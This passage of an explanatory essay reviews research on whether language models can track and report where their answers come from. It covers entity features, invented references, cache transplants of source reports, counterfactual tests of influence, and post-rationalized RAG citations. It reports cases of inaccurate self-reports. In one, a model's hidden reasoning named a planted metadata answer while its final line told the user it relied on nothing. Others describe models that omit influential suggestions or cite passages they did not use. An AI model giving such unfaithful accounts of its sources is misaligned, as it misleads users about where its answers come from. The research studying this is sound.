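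They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. Some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. "Michael Jordan" activated a known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated an unknown-entity feature.

To see whether these features affected the answers, the researchers changed the model's internal state directly:

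new state = old state + α × d

where d is the direction that represents the feature and α is the strength of the change. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the smaller Gemma model refuse nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities, and it could also make the model refuse to answer about a famous basketball player. Strengthening the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals. In one case, it led the model to make up facts about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in a Llama model.

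Research on Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025 found a related mechanism. Features for "can't answer" seemed to be active by default, and features for familiar people or topics suppressed them. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, a famous paper that Karpathy didn't write. When asked about a less famous researcher, it replied that it couldn't confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the familiarity features, and suppressing those features strongly enough made the model decline the question about him too.

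The model recognised a name and answered as if it also knew the person's papers. This resembles the false fame experiment, in which people took a name's familiarity as a sign that the person was famous. But the model misjudged whether it had an answer, rather than where an answer came from. The paper it named was also real, so the example shows how a model can start guessing about references, but not why it would invent a title.

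### Could a model mistake its own invention for a memory?

A defender of the source-tracking account could reply that the people who remembered hearing *needle* did have a source for the word, which was their own thoughts. An invented title also has a source, the model that produced it. If the model treats a title it made up as one it learned from the literature, the mistake would be a failure of reality monitoring.

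This reply can satisfy all four premises, but too easily, because every wrong guess is something a model produced and then presented as fact. If that were enough, every false statement would be a reality-monitoring error and the account would explain nothing. The timing also differs, since the listeners thought of *needle* and later misjudged their memory of that thought. A model writing a title for the first time has no earlier thought to misjudge, unless it drafted the title while reasoning.

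The reply is specific only if recalled and invented references differ inside the model in a way it can use, and the model misjudges that difference when it writes the reference. If the model registers that a title is a guess but gives it anyway, the grading argument is a better explanation.

There is some evidence of a usable difference. Chen and colleagues trained linear probes to detect errors from the internal activity of Qwen2.5-32B. They measured the chance that a probe would score a randomly chosen wrong entry higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The chance was between 0.81 and 0.92 when probes were tested on the field they were trained on, such as authors or titles, but between 0.46 and 0.59 when they were tested on a different field.

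The model's activity contains signs of a wrong author list and signs of a wrong title, but the probes found no shared sign that a reference is invented. They also read the activity at the words of the field itself, which may be too late for the model to avoid writing them. Turning down a small set of neurons linked to these errors improved the references, while turning down random neurons did not. This suggests improved recall rather than improved monitoring, because better monitoring should make a model withhold references it can't recall.

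Another approach is to ask a model about its own references. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) had six models each produce 1,000 titles on computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a web search for its exact words found nothing, and 46.8% of GPT-4's titles were invented by this measure. They then questioned the same model about each title in new sessions. They asked directly, ten times, whether the work existed. They also tested this indirectly by asking three times who had written the work and checking whether the answers matched.

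The indirect question is based on police interviews, in which separate witnesses are more likely to agree on the details of something that really happened. In the researchers' illustration, the model answers that an invented paper, *Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey*, exists but lists different authors each time. On the same scale as the probes, GPT-4 scored 0.88 with the indirect question and 0.89 with the best version of the direct one. The methods worked poorly for the weakest models.

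Some invented references passed both kinds of check. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and attributed it all three times to Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The invented title was close enough to the real one to produce a stable but false attribution, so the source-tracking account applies more readily here than to a title that resembles no real one.

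Agrawal and colleagues think their results suggest that the problem may lie in how models generate text, since the models already contain the information needed to catch many invented references. This helps the reality-monitoring reply, because it suggests that the models had a usable difference between real and invented references but didn't use it. But inconsistent answers about authors mainly show that the model lacks information about who the authors are, which Kalai and colleagues would also predict. And when a model rejects its own invented title in a new session, we can't tell whether it had originally mistaken the title for a real one or had been guessing.

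Varying the penalty for mistakes would help to separate these possibilities. A model that guesses because guessing is rewarded should stop when errors are penalized heavily enough, but not if it mistakes its inventions for memories. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* instructed models to cite only papers they were confident existed, and most of their references still failed the audit's stricter check. DeepSeek-V3 likewise did not follow the instruction to give a birthday only if it knew it. However, the audit's prompts also required at least eight papers, and a model trained to guess might do so regardless of the instructions.

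A better test would drop the quota and tell the model that every false reference carries a penalty. It would use only topics on which the model had already invented titles and then rejected them in separate sessions. If the model stopped inventing titles, it had probably been guessing. If it continued even after training that actually penalised false references, the case for a reality-monitoring error would be much stronger. Until someone runs such a test, missing knowledge and a habit of answering anyway remain the better explanation for most invented references.

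## Whether a model can report which source gave it an answer

Ordinary training leaves a model with little information about which document a fact came from. A model is better able to identify a document in its context as the source, because it still has both the text and the stored state from reading it. A user can ask, "Did you get that from the document, or did you already know it?" The reply is a source report, the model's statement of where its answer came from. A plausible report is little proof by itself that the model can identify its source, since anyone reading the finished conversation could guess at it.

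Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) studied what these reports depend on in *Context or Knowledge*. They let a model answer a question, changed part of its stored state, and then asked it for the source of its answer.

### Three ways to answer "Where did you get that?"

In their example, the researchers tell a model to follow a relevant document even if it contradicts the model's own knowledge. The model then reads a one-sentence document and answers the question "What is the capital of France?", sometimes with "Tokyo" because the document says so. The researchers then ask whether the answer came from the document ("context") or the model's own knowledge ("knowledge").

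| Document | Answer | Source report |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | context |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | context |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | knowledge |

Afendulev and colleagues considered three explanations for the last column:

- *Re-reading.* The model looks at the document again and checks whether it contains the answer. Changing the document after the answer should then change the report.
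- *Judging.* The model checks whether the answer fits what it knows. The same answer should then always get the same report.
- *A stored trace.* While answering, the model leaves information about the source in its key-value cache, and it uses that information later. Moving the stored state into another conversation should then move the report with it.

The table is evidence against the simplest form of judging, because "Paris" fits the model's knowledge equally well in three rows, yet the model gives two different reports across them. Re-reading, however, could explain every row.

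### Changing the document after the answer

The experiment used 155 candidate facts about topics such as capitals, chemical symbols, painters and inventors. It tested two OLMo models and two Qwen3 models, with 7 to 32 billion weights. For each fact, all the documents were the same length in tokens, so the question and answer occupied the same positions whichever document came before them. This let the researchers copy stored entries from one run into another.

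One experiment tested whether models re-read the document when reporting where an answer came from. It used runs in which the model had read that the capital of France is Tokyo and had answered "Tokyo". The document's entries in the cache were deleted or replaced with entries for a sentence about something else, such as the capital of Canada, while the entries for the question and answer were kept. A model that re-read the document would then have found no support for "Tokyo", but all four models still reported "context" as the source every time.

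The opposite change, adding a document, had no effect on the reports either. When a model had answered "Paris" from memory and the researchers then gave it a document stating that the capital was Paris, it still reported "knowledge" as its source, even though it could quote the document on request.

### Moving the stored state to another conversation

The next test paired runs that had the same question and answer but different reports. One run might include the document about Paris and the other the sentence about snow. The model answers "Paris" in both, but it reports "context" in the first and "knowledge" in the second.

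Afendulev and colleagues copied the stored entries for the question and answer from the Paris run into the snow run, then asked for the source. The snow run reported "context", although its document was still about snow and the conversation was unchanged. Copying in the other direction made the Paris run report "knowledge". On all four models, every eligible report matched the run that supplied the entries. Copying entries between runs with the same kind of document changed no reports, so the copying itself didn't cause the changes.

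This rules out judging as a full explanation, because the answer and the model's weights were the same before and after the copy. Re-reading and judging could still play some part. The original document and the model's knowledge both helped shape the stored state.

Most of the effect came from the entries for the question. On three of the four models, copying only those entries changed 75% to 100% of the reports, while copying only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. The larger OLMo model gave a more mixed result. A model computes its state for the question before it writes any of the answer, so it seems that much of the trace exists before the answer does.

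The researchers repeated both tests with paragraphs from Wikipedia. After they deleted or replaced a paragraph containing a false answer, at least 98.4% of reports were still "context". Between 97.2% and 100% of reports matched the copied entries.

### Which part of the state matters

To find out what in the cache carried the effect, Afendulev and colleagues worked with the two smaller models. They compared runs with a supporting document and runs with an irrelevant one, and took the average difference between their stored value vectors:

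d = average value with a supporting document − average value with an irrelevant document

They then added α × d to the stored values for new questions and answers, or subtracted it, much as Ferrando and colleagues strengthened the features for known and unknown entities. They calculated d from some kinds of fact and tested it on others, so it couldn't simply encode particular facts. Adding d pushed reports toward "context" and subtracting it pushed them toward "knowledge". At α = 3, this changed every report from the Qwen model and at least 98.9% from the OLMo model. Random changes of the same size altered at most 1.1% of reports.

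*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (2026) raises a general problem with experiments like this. Researchers can often find an internal pattern that predicts whether a model will follow its context or its memory, and can change the model's choice by altering the pattern, but this doesn't prove that the model uses the pattern when nobody interferes.

A further test by Afendulev and colleagues partly answers this for source reports. They copied only the part of another run's keys and values that lay along the directions they had found, without amplifying it. This changed 97.9% of reports on OLMo and all of them on Qwen. When they instead copied everything except that part, almost no reports changed. That part made up only about 12% to 36% of the measured difference between the runs.

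The same directions also affected the answers. The researchers could switch an answer from "Tokyo" to "Paris" or back by editing the values while the model read the question and answered, even when the instructions favoured the other source. Edits toward memory switched 71% of answers on OLMo and 51% on Qwen, and edits toward the document switched 85% and 73%. The state behind the report is therefore connected to the choice of source, though the effect on answers was weaker and depended more on the prompt.

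### What "every eligible report" leaves out

The researchers kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report for that kind of document, as shown in the table. This removed at most 8% of runs in most conditions, but 18% to 19% for the smaller OLMo model with irrelevant documents, mainly because the model refused to answer. The filter makes sense for an experiment about causes, since each edit has to start from a known report. But the 100% figure means that reports followed the stored state, not that models always name their sources correctly.

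The facts were also short and simple, and the researchers used only one wording of the source question. A long answer that draws on several documents and on the model's own knowledge would be a harder test, and nobody has yet tried the cache transplant on such an answer.

The most important limit is that it's unclear whether the trace records that the model *used* the document or only that the document *contained* an answer. In this experiment, the model usually used the document when it contained an answer. The exceptions are runs where, for example, a document gives the capital as Tokyo and the model ignores it and answers "Paris", but the main tests excluded those runs because the answer wasn't the expected one.

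A follow-up experiment kept the document the same and changed the instructions, so that the model sometimes answered "Tokyo" and sometimes "Paris". The resulting directions could also change the model's reports. But both the answer and the source differed, so Afendulev and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a record of use.

Even the expected reports are open to question, because the researchers chose facts that each model could recall without help. When the model read a document that gave Paris as the capital of France and answered "Paris", the researchers expected it to report "context" as its source, but it would have given the same answer without the document.

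### Asking what would have happened without the information

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, measure something easier to observe than whether a model used a piece of information. They ask a model a question and include information that points to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion. Then they remove the information and ask the question four more times.

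- The information is *influential* if the model gives the suggested answer with it, but at most once in the four runs without it.
- It is *non-influential* if the model gives some other answer, or gives the suggested answer in at least three of the four runs anyway.
- If the model gives the suggested answer in exactly two of the four, they leave the case out.

Two cases from Qwen3-8B show the difference between influential and non-influential suggestions. In the first, a user suggested that Patrick Duffy played J.R. Ewing in the TV series *Dallas*, and the model agreed. The suggestion was influential because the model correctly answered "Bobby Ewing" all four times without it. In the second, a user suggested that a game of Monopoly has 32 houses. This suggestion was non-influential because the model gave that number every time, with or without it.

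The model got the source wrong in both cases. It reported relying on nothing for "J.R. Ewing", which Zhou and colleagues call an *omission*. It credited the user with "32" and said it would not have given this answer otherwise, which is a *false attribution*. An omission looks like inadvertent plagiarism, while a false attribution credits an outside source with something the model would have produced by itself.

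By this test, a model that reads "The capital of France is Paris" and reports "context" as its source has made a false attribution, whereas Afendulev and colleagues count the same report as the expected one. They disagree because a source can be used without changing the answer, as when a person reads out a fact she already knew. Zhou and colleagues accept that information may reinforce an answer inside the model without changing it, but their test measures only whether the answer changed.

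They score models by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of influential information credited + share of non-influential information not credited)

In October 2026, researchers tested eleven frontier models on 1,708 questions, each with a right and a wrong suggestion from a user who was "really not sure". They instructed the models in the prompt to end by naming any information their answer depended on. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66, on a measure where crediting everything or crediting nothing scores 0.5.

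Nine of the eleven models credited between 1% and 31% of influential suggestions. Claude Opus 5.5 credited 10% and GPT-6.1-sol credited 17%. GPT-5 mini credited 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 0.66, which is the average of the share of influential suggestions it credited (55%) and the share of other suggestions it correctly left out (77%). When a model's final line named no source, the rest of its reply disclosed the influence in at most 3% of the influential cases the researchers checked.

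These models gave in to few wrong suggestions, 0.6% to 5.9% on trivia questions and 3.1% to 11.8% on questions about common misconceptions. But when they did give in, the user usually couldn't tell from the reply.

### Training models to give credit

Zhou and colleagues also developed a training method called CREDIT (Counterfactual Relabeling for Dependence on Information Training). The model first answers questions and writes a final line about what it relied on. The removal test then shows whether the information was influential, so no human has to label anything. The researchers correct the final line to match the test, leave the reasoning and answer as the model wrote them, and train the model on the result.

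The training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, tool outputs, and answers from another AI. The table shows the results for user suggestions on questions outside the training data.

| Model | Balanced accuracy before | After | Correct answers after a wrong suggestion, before → after | Correct answers after a right suggestion, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.49 | 0.86 | 59% → 57% | 87% → 86% |
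| Qwen3-14B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 67% → 69% | 90% → 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.60 | 0.87 | 23% → 23% | 78% → 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.62 | 0.85 | 40% → 40% | 74% → 87% |

The answers hardly changed, except that the Llama-based model improved when the suggestion was right. A model that had followed wrong suggestions before training still followed them, but now usually disclosed that it had done so. This is expected, because the method keeps the model's original answers. So a model can become much better at reporting its sources without becoming more accurate.

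The scores need careful interpretation because a much simpler rule does nearly as well. Attributing the answer to the user whenever it matches the user's suggestion scores between 0.76 and 0.89 on the three main models, because a model rarely gives the suggested wrong answer unless the suggestion influenced it. But a report would help most when the answer and suggestion agree and the user wants to know whether that agreement is independent support. The rule is useless in those cases, scoring 0.5, while the three main models scored between 0.74 and 0.82 on them after training.

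Training with shuffled labels left Qwen3-8B at 0.50, so practice in writing the final line wasn't enough. A more explicit instruction didn't do much either. The gains partly carried over to kinds of information left out of the training. For answers hidden in a question's metadata, Qwen3-8B rose from 0.51 to 0.75, but for notes in the system prompt, where developers put their instructions, it rose only from 0.62 to 0.63.

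In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah (2026) uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for disclosing what affected its decision, and reports that this works. Zhou and colleagues tried a version of this method, and its results stayed at chance, but they had left out three parts, so they draw no conclusion about Cheah's method.

### An accurate report can come from the wrong place

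This kind of training can produce accurate reports that don't depend on the quantity being reported. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained language models to report internal quantities, such as how active a particular neuron was. The reports matched the neurons' normal activity well, but they often failed to change when the researchers replaced a neuron's activity with another value, especially in later layers. The models had learned to estimate the activity from other signals that usually go along with it, which Tang and colleagues call *causal bypass*. They fixed most of it by including replaced values in the training.

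CREDIT could have the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues built a classifier that saw only the question and the suggested answer, and it predicted fairly well which suggestions would be influential. It scored 0.78 on the scale used in the earlier probe studies, where 0.5 is chance. A model could also learn which questions it tends to be unsure about and credit the user on those, without using any record of how it reached its answer. Adding the model's own report raised the score to 0.87, so the reports contained additional information. Zhou and colleagues claim that the model reports accurately, but they don't claim that it introspects.

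*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) requires a report to be both accurate and grounded, meaning that changing the internal property would change the report. Afendulev and colleagues have good evidence of grounding but did not measure how accurate reports are in ordinary use, while Zhou and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test grounding. Copying the cache between runs of a model trained with CREDIT would show whether the improved reports are still grounded in the stored state.

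### Why checking from outside is hard too

Context attribution methods estimate how much each passage in the context contributed to an answer without relying on the model's own report. Most remove passages and measure how much less likely the answer becomes. This works when a passage is the model's only source for a fact. If the model also learned the fact in training, removing the passage changes little, so the passage gets a low score even if the model used it.

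Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four such methods. They fine-tuned three open models on text about cybersecurity, then gave them questions with six passages each, three from the fine-tuning text and three from text left out of it. They adapted each method to separate passages the model had learned from those that were new to it. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods also ranked the same passages quite differently before and after fine-tuning. For the three methods based on the answer's probability, scores tended to fall once the model had learned the material.

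The sorting test is a little unfair to the methods, because a label records where a passage came from, not what the model did with it. A model could learn a fact in training and still take it from the text it is given. Fine-tuning is also only a substitute for the original training, which is much longer. But the shift in rankings doesn't depend on the labels, and it shows that a low score can mean either that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says.

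Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, altered facts in the documents to establish whether each answer came from the model's memory or from its context. Scores based on removing one passage at a time distinguished the two only weakly, at 0.54 to 0.67 on the same scale as the probes. Their best detector did better, but they conclude that it measures what the model knew rather than what it used.

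Evidence that a model has seen a document before also does not establish that it answered from memory, though the two are easy to confuse. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method called Computational Reality Monitoring, named after the human process. It compares a model's internal activity with and without a passage in the context to estimate whether the passage was in the training data. Across nine models it scored between 0.71 and 0.95, while methods based only on the probability of the text scored between 0.55 and 0.60.

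Yu and colleagues say that this doesn't show which source the model used for any one answer. A model can take its answer from a familiar document, or answer from memory even when given an unfamiliar one. The passages they counted as familiar came from Wikipedia before March 2017 and the rest from after February 2018, so some of the difference might reflect the passages' age. The method did no better than chance on another collection of Wikipedia passages, a result Yu and colleagues attribute to how that collection was divided. Despite its name, the method tests whether a model has seen a text before, which is closer to item detection than to reality monitoring.

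### Tags, features and habits

In the cache transplant, one small part of the stored state determines the model's report almost by itself. This might suggest that a language model's answer, unlike a person's memory, carries a tag naming its source. Whether "tag" is the right word depends on what that part represents.

If the trace represents "this answer came from the document", it works like a tag. But it might represent only "the document was about this question", in which case the model is inferring the source from a feature, as people do when they assume that a restaurant tip came from a magazine. That inference would usually be right for a model that follows relevant documents, but wrong whenever the model ignored one. Most of the trace was in the question's entries, which is consistent with this kind of inference, but equally consistent with the model having chosen its source before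 starting to answer.

The closest human counterpart to a model's record of where an answer came from is probably cognitive operations, the traces of earlier thinking. Language models keep other traces of this sort. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) found that a model works out its confidence while producing an answer and retrieves the result if later asked for a rating. In a related experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put an out-of-place word into a Claude model's reply and asked if it had meant to say it. The model usually said it had not, but was more likely to accept the word as intended if the researchers had activated the matching concept beforehand.

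People can also check such traces against what else they know. The models in the transplant experiment had a document in their context that contradicted their report, but they didn't correct the report. However, they had to choose between two words, and the researchers had turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show what a model would do with room to check.

Qwen3-8B was tested in both the cache study and the removal study, and it reported its sources far more reliably in the first. In each condition of the cache study, at least 92% of its runs began with the expected answer and report. In the main test of the removal study, before training, it credited none of the influential user suggestions. So a model that can report its source in one setting may not do so in another. In the cache study, the model was given a labelled document, told to use it, and offered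 two possible reports. In the removal study, it was given a tentative suggestion and had to name its sources in its own words, and it usually wrote "none".

Some of the failure therefore seems to occur because the model doesn't report information it has. Zhou and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3-8B to acknowledge influential suggestions in its reasoning, which users don't see. Its reasoning then reached a balanced accuracy of 0.74, but its final line stayed at 0.50.

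The removal test also requires information that even a complete trace of a single run may not contain. To report correctly on the 32 Monopoly houses, a model has to work out what it would have answered if the user had suggested nothing. It never ran that conversation, so it may have to guess. After training, both kinds of error were more common when the model's answers without the information varied from run to run, which is when that guess would be hardest.

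In another case, the trained Qwen3-8B was asked which leader Ramón Mercader assassinated, and the question's metadata contained a false "verified answer", Fidel Castro. The model answered "Castro", although without the metadata it answered "Leon Trotsky" all four times. Its reasoning correctly named the metadata as its source, but its final line falsely told the user that it had relied on nothing. Confusion about the source can't explain the wrong answer, because the model had identified where "Castro" came from and used it anyway.

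## Citations to documents the model did not use

A footnote in a chatbot's answer is also a source report, and the kind most users see. When a system can search, the footnote usually links to a real page that was in the model's context, but the model may not have used that page to produce the answer, even if the two agree.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, therefore separate two properties of a citation. A citation is *correct* if the cited document supports the statement. It is *faithful* if the model actually used that document to produce the statement. Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra", and cites a page:

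| | The model used the page | The model didn't use the page |
|---|---|---|
| **The page supports the answer** | The page names Canberra as the capital, and the model took the answer from it. | The page names Canberra as the capital, but the model answered from its weights. |
| **The page doesn't support the answer** | The page describes a visit to parliament in Canberra. It led the model to the answer without naming the capital. | The page reviews restaurants in Canberra. The model answered from its weights and cited the page because the name matched. |

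A reader who opens the page can distinguish the two rows, but distinguishing the columns is much harder because the two cases in each row can produce identical text.

The formal definition in Wallat and colleagues is stricter than the table. A citation is faithful only if it points to a retrieved document that both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. By that definition, a citation to the page about the visit to parliament would not be faithful, even though the model used the page. Keeping support and causal effect separate is more useful for studying source tracking, since a model can correctly identify which page it used and still be wrong about what the page supports.

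The top right cell is an example of *post-rationalization*, in which a model produces an answer first and then attaches a citation that fits it. Some systems do this by design, writing the whole answer before searching for pages to support it. Other systems show the model the documents first and have it cite them as it writes, so their citations could be faithful but aren't guaranteed to be.

A page can support an answer even if the model did not use it. Scholars often write a sentence from general knowledge and then look for a paper to cite, and nobody accuses them of confusing their sources. Wallat and colleagues argue that the difference still matters in fields such as law and medicine, where the documents are hard to check and users partly rely on the citation as a sign that the model worked from them. This is a good reason to care about post-rationalization's effect on trust, but it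 doesn't make post-rationalization a cause of factual errors. The Canberra answer is true, so there is no error for the source-tracking account to explain. There would be one if the answer in the weights were wrong or out of date and the citation made it look freshly checked.

### Planting words in another document

If a model cites documents for what they say, adding a few stray words to an irrelevant document shouldn't change which ones it cites. Wallat and colleagues tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from retrieved documents. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real users' questions that Wikipedia can answer, with five passages for each question.

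Command R+ marks which words of its answer come from which passage. The researchers took a short cited phrase from its answer, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. The phrase alone doesn't establish which penguin is the biggest, so they treated a citation to the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalization.

The model cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when the passage came from a random document, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

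The paper's abstract describes the highest of these figures, 57%, as the share of citations that lack faithfulness. It is actually the share of altered passages of one kind that Command R+ cited, counting only the runs in which the model repeated the original phrase. The figure doesn't measure what share of the model's ordinary citations point to documents it didn't use. The experiment started from those citations, and the researchers had no way of telling which were faithful.

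### The Joker and the cartoon

Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), using a much smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and adding a control. They instructed the model to answer only from five numbered passages and to end every sentence with exactly one citation. They then copied four consecutive words from a sentence in its answer into a retrieved passage that the model hadn't cited for that sentence, leaving the originally cited passage in place.

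One question was who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. The model correctly answered Heath Ledger and cited a passage about him that contains the answer. Another of the five passages was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, which mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. With the words "Heath Ledger plays the" added to the end of that summary, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary instead.

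To measure how often this happened, they had to match sentences between the two runs, because the model might word its second answer differently. They chose the new sentence that shared the most words with the old one and checked whether it cited the altered passage. They then calculated

attributable rate = P(cites the passage | words added) − P(cites the passage | nothing added)

The second term is the *no-planting control*. It is needed because a model might have cited the passage even without the added words.

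For the main version of the test, the control is zero by construction. Removing the four words restores the original context, and the researchers had set the model always to choose its most likely next token, so it would simply write its original answer again. They had picked the passage because that answer didn't cite it for the sentence in question. The rates for the unmodified Qwen model were therefore due entirely to the added words:

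- 14.0% on Natural Questions (52 of 371 claims)
- 9.1% on QAMPARI, whose questions have many answers (29 of 319)
- 14.8% on HAGRID, which also uses Wikipedia (64 of 433)
- 2.9% on RAGTruth, which uses other web pages (25 of 864)

The low rate on RAGTruth remains unexplained. Its passages differ from Wikipedia's and its answers are longer, and four collections are too few to separate the effects of these two differences.

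In a second version, the researchers replaced an uncited passage with one from a different question and added the words to that passage. Here they had to measure a control without the added words, since the model might cite a passage just because it was out of place. It did so in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

The control mattered far more in a third version, where they added the words to a passage that the model had already cited for another sentence. The model cited that passage somewhere in the answer between 79% and 90% of the time. This is not evidence of post-rationalization, because they had selected passages that the model cited, so the rate without the added words was 100%. When they counted only citations attached to the sentence they had copied from, between 10.6% and 19.7% were attributable to the added words.

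The missing control does not explain why the main rate fell from 57% for Command R+ to 14.0% or less than 15% elsewhere, since the control for that version is zero. The two studies used different models and chose the words differently. Khan and Bhuyan also counted every claim, whether or not the model repeated the words. Their rule of one citation per sentence may also have lowered the rate. Command R+ could attach several citations to a phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and still cite the original, whereas Qwen could cite only one of them per sentence.

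### What a moved citation shows

Khan and Bhuyan summarise their Wikipedia results as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven. Taken literally, that figure has the same problem as the 57%. Qwen may well have taken Ledger's name from the passage about Ledger when it answered the Joker question, so its first citation may have been faithful, and the experiment made the second one misleading.

The rate could also miss unfaithful citations. Suppose a model answers from its weights, reads all five passages for meaning, and cites the only one that supports the answer. Adding four words elsewhere wouldn't change its citation, even though it never used the cited passage to produce the answer. The rate is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on post-rationalization in ordinary use. It does show that in some cases the choice of citation depended on where certain words appeared, even though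 the document that supported the answer hadn't changed.

Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading of even those cases. The prompt told the model to use the passages, and after the change, some of the answer's words were in the cartoon summary. A model that cites it might be following the instruction, if clumsily. They haven't checked a sample by hand to see how often this reading fits. It fits the Joker example poorly, because "Heath Ledger plays the" stops before saying whom he plays. The added words always came at the end of a passage, so their position could also explain part of the effect.

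### Rewarding right answers did not fix the citations

Companies increasingly train search agents with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. Rewarding correct answers might also teach the model to rely on its documents and cite them properly. Khan and Bhuyan tested three agents that other researchers had trained this way from the same Qwen model. The table shows how often the citation followed the four words in the main version of the test.

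| Questions | Original Qwen model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

None of the agents clearly improved. The only statistically reliable difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search did 3.0 percentage points worse than the original model. The likely reason is that the reward was based on comparing the final answer with a reference answer and did not depend on the link between a sentence and its citation, so an agent could cite the wrong passage and still receive the full reward.

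The study would probably have detected a change of about seven points, but could easily have missed one of two or three. It also stopped the agents from searching and gave every model the same passages, which made the comparison fair but didn't match how the agents were trained. Search-R1 replied "I don't know" to 52% of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37% for the original model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. The result doesn't rule out an improvement when agents search for themselves.

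Khan and Bhuyan propose training models with the planting test, penalising a model whenever its citation follows the added words. This might work, but a model could learn to ignore stray phrases at the end of a passage without learning to keep track of which passage it used. Researchers would need a different test to tell which of these the model had learned.

### How one model decides to add a citation

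Experiments on answers give only indirect evidence of how a model chooses its citations. Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internals of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, in *How Do LLMs Cite?* to see what makes it write a citation at all.

The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with a sentence that answered it and once with a similar sentence about something else. For the capital of Uganda, the useful sentence was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." They instructed the model to cite the document if it used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge without a citation. They also supplied the beginning of the answer, so the model only had to name the city and then either open a bracket for a citation or end the sentence with a full stop.

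They measured the model's preference as the difference between its scores for those two tokens before softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

preference = score of "[" − score of "."

Then they copied one piece of internal activity at a time from one run into the other, a technique called *activation patching*, and calculated how much of the difference between the runs it transferred:

effect = (preference after copying − preference with irrelevant document) / (preference with relevant document − preference with irrelevant document)

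If the preference for citing were 4 with the relevant document and −4 with the irrelevant one, the difference would be 8. If copying a piece of activity from the first run into the second raised the preference from −4 to 0, the effect would be 4/8, or 0.5, meaning that piece restored half of the difference.

The process they found has roughly three stages. In the first layers, the model registers that a name in the document, such as "Uganda", appears again in the question. The question is identical in both runs, yet changing the activity at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or remove the citation. The activity there seems to indicate that the document has mentioned this name.

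In the middle layers, many components add to the signal, and van Dort and Heuss suggest that these components detect several conditions that must all hold. Disrupting a single attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any one head typically brought back only 10% to 30%, so a citation is easier to prevent than to produce. In the later layers, the signals combine around the end of the answer and make either the bracket or the full stop more likely. The measure can't distinguish a late component that promotes the citation from one that only makes the full stop less likely.

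To test whether these components controlled citing, the researchers scaled the components' output up or down. Multiplying it by 1.2 restored more than 90% of the citations that the model had wrongly left out, with little effect on its answers. Multiplying the output of a more strictly selected set of components by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents. On harder questions that needed several documents, strengthening the components raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right ones from 0.1% to 2.4%, a large relative gain that still left nearly all answers with incomplete or wrong citations.

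van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on shallow matching of names, and that this process may run alongside the one that produces the answer instead of following from it. They found that the model's internal activity at the answer itself was not among the strongest influences on the citation, as it should be if citing depended on how the model got the answer. However, they didn't trace how the model produced the answer, so they couldn't compare the two processes directly.

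The irrelevant documents also can't show whether a matching name is enough to prompt a citation, because a sentence about another country lacks both the name "Uganda" and the answer. A sentence such as "Uganda exports coffee" would test this, since it contains the name without the answer. The Joker example suggests that a matching name isn't always enough, at least in Qwen. The cartoon summary already mentioned Batman and the Joker, but the model didn't cite it until the summary also contained words from the answer.

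The cache transplant by Afendulev and colleagues left open whether the stored trace records use of a document or only its relevance. The mark on "Uganda" bears on this question, because a mark that links a name in the question to the same name in the document would record relevance. However, nobody has shown that the two experiments found the same thing, and they used different models.

### How far this resembles human judgement

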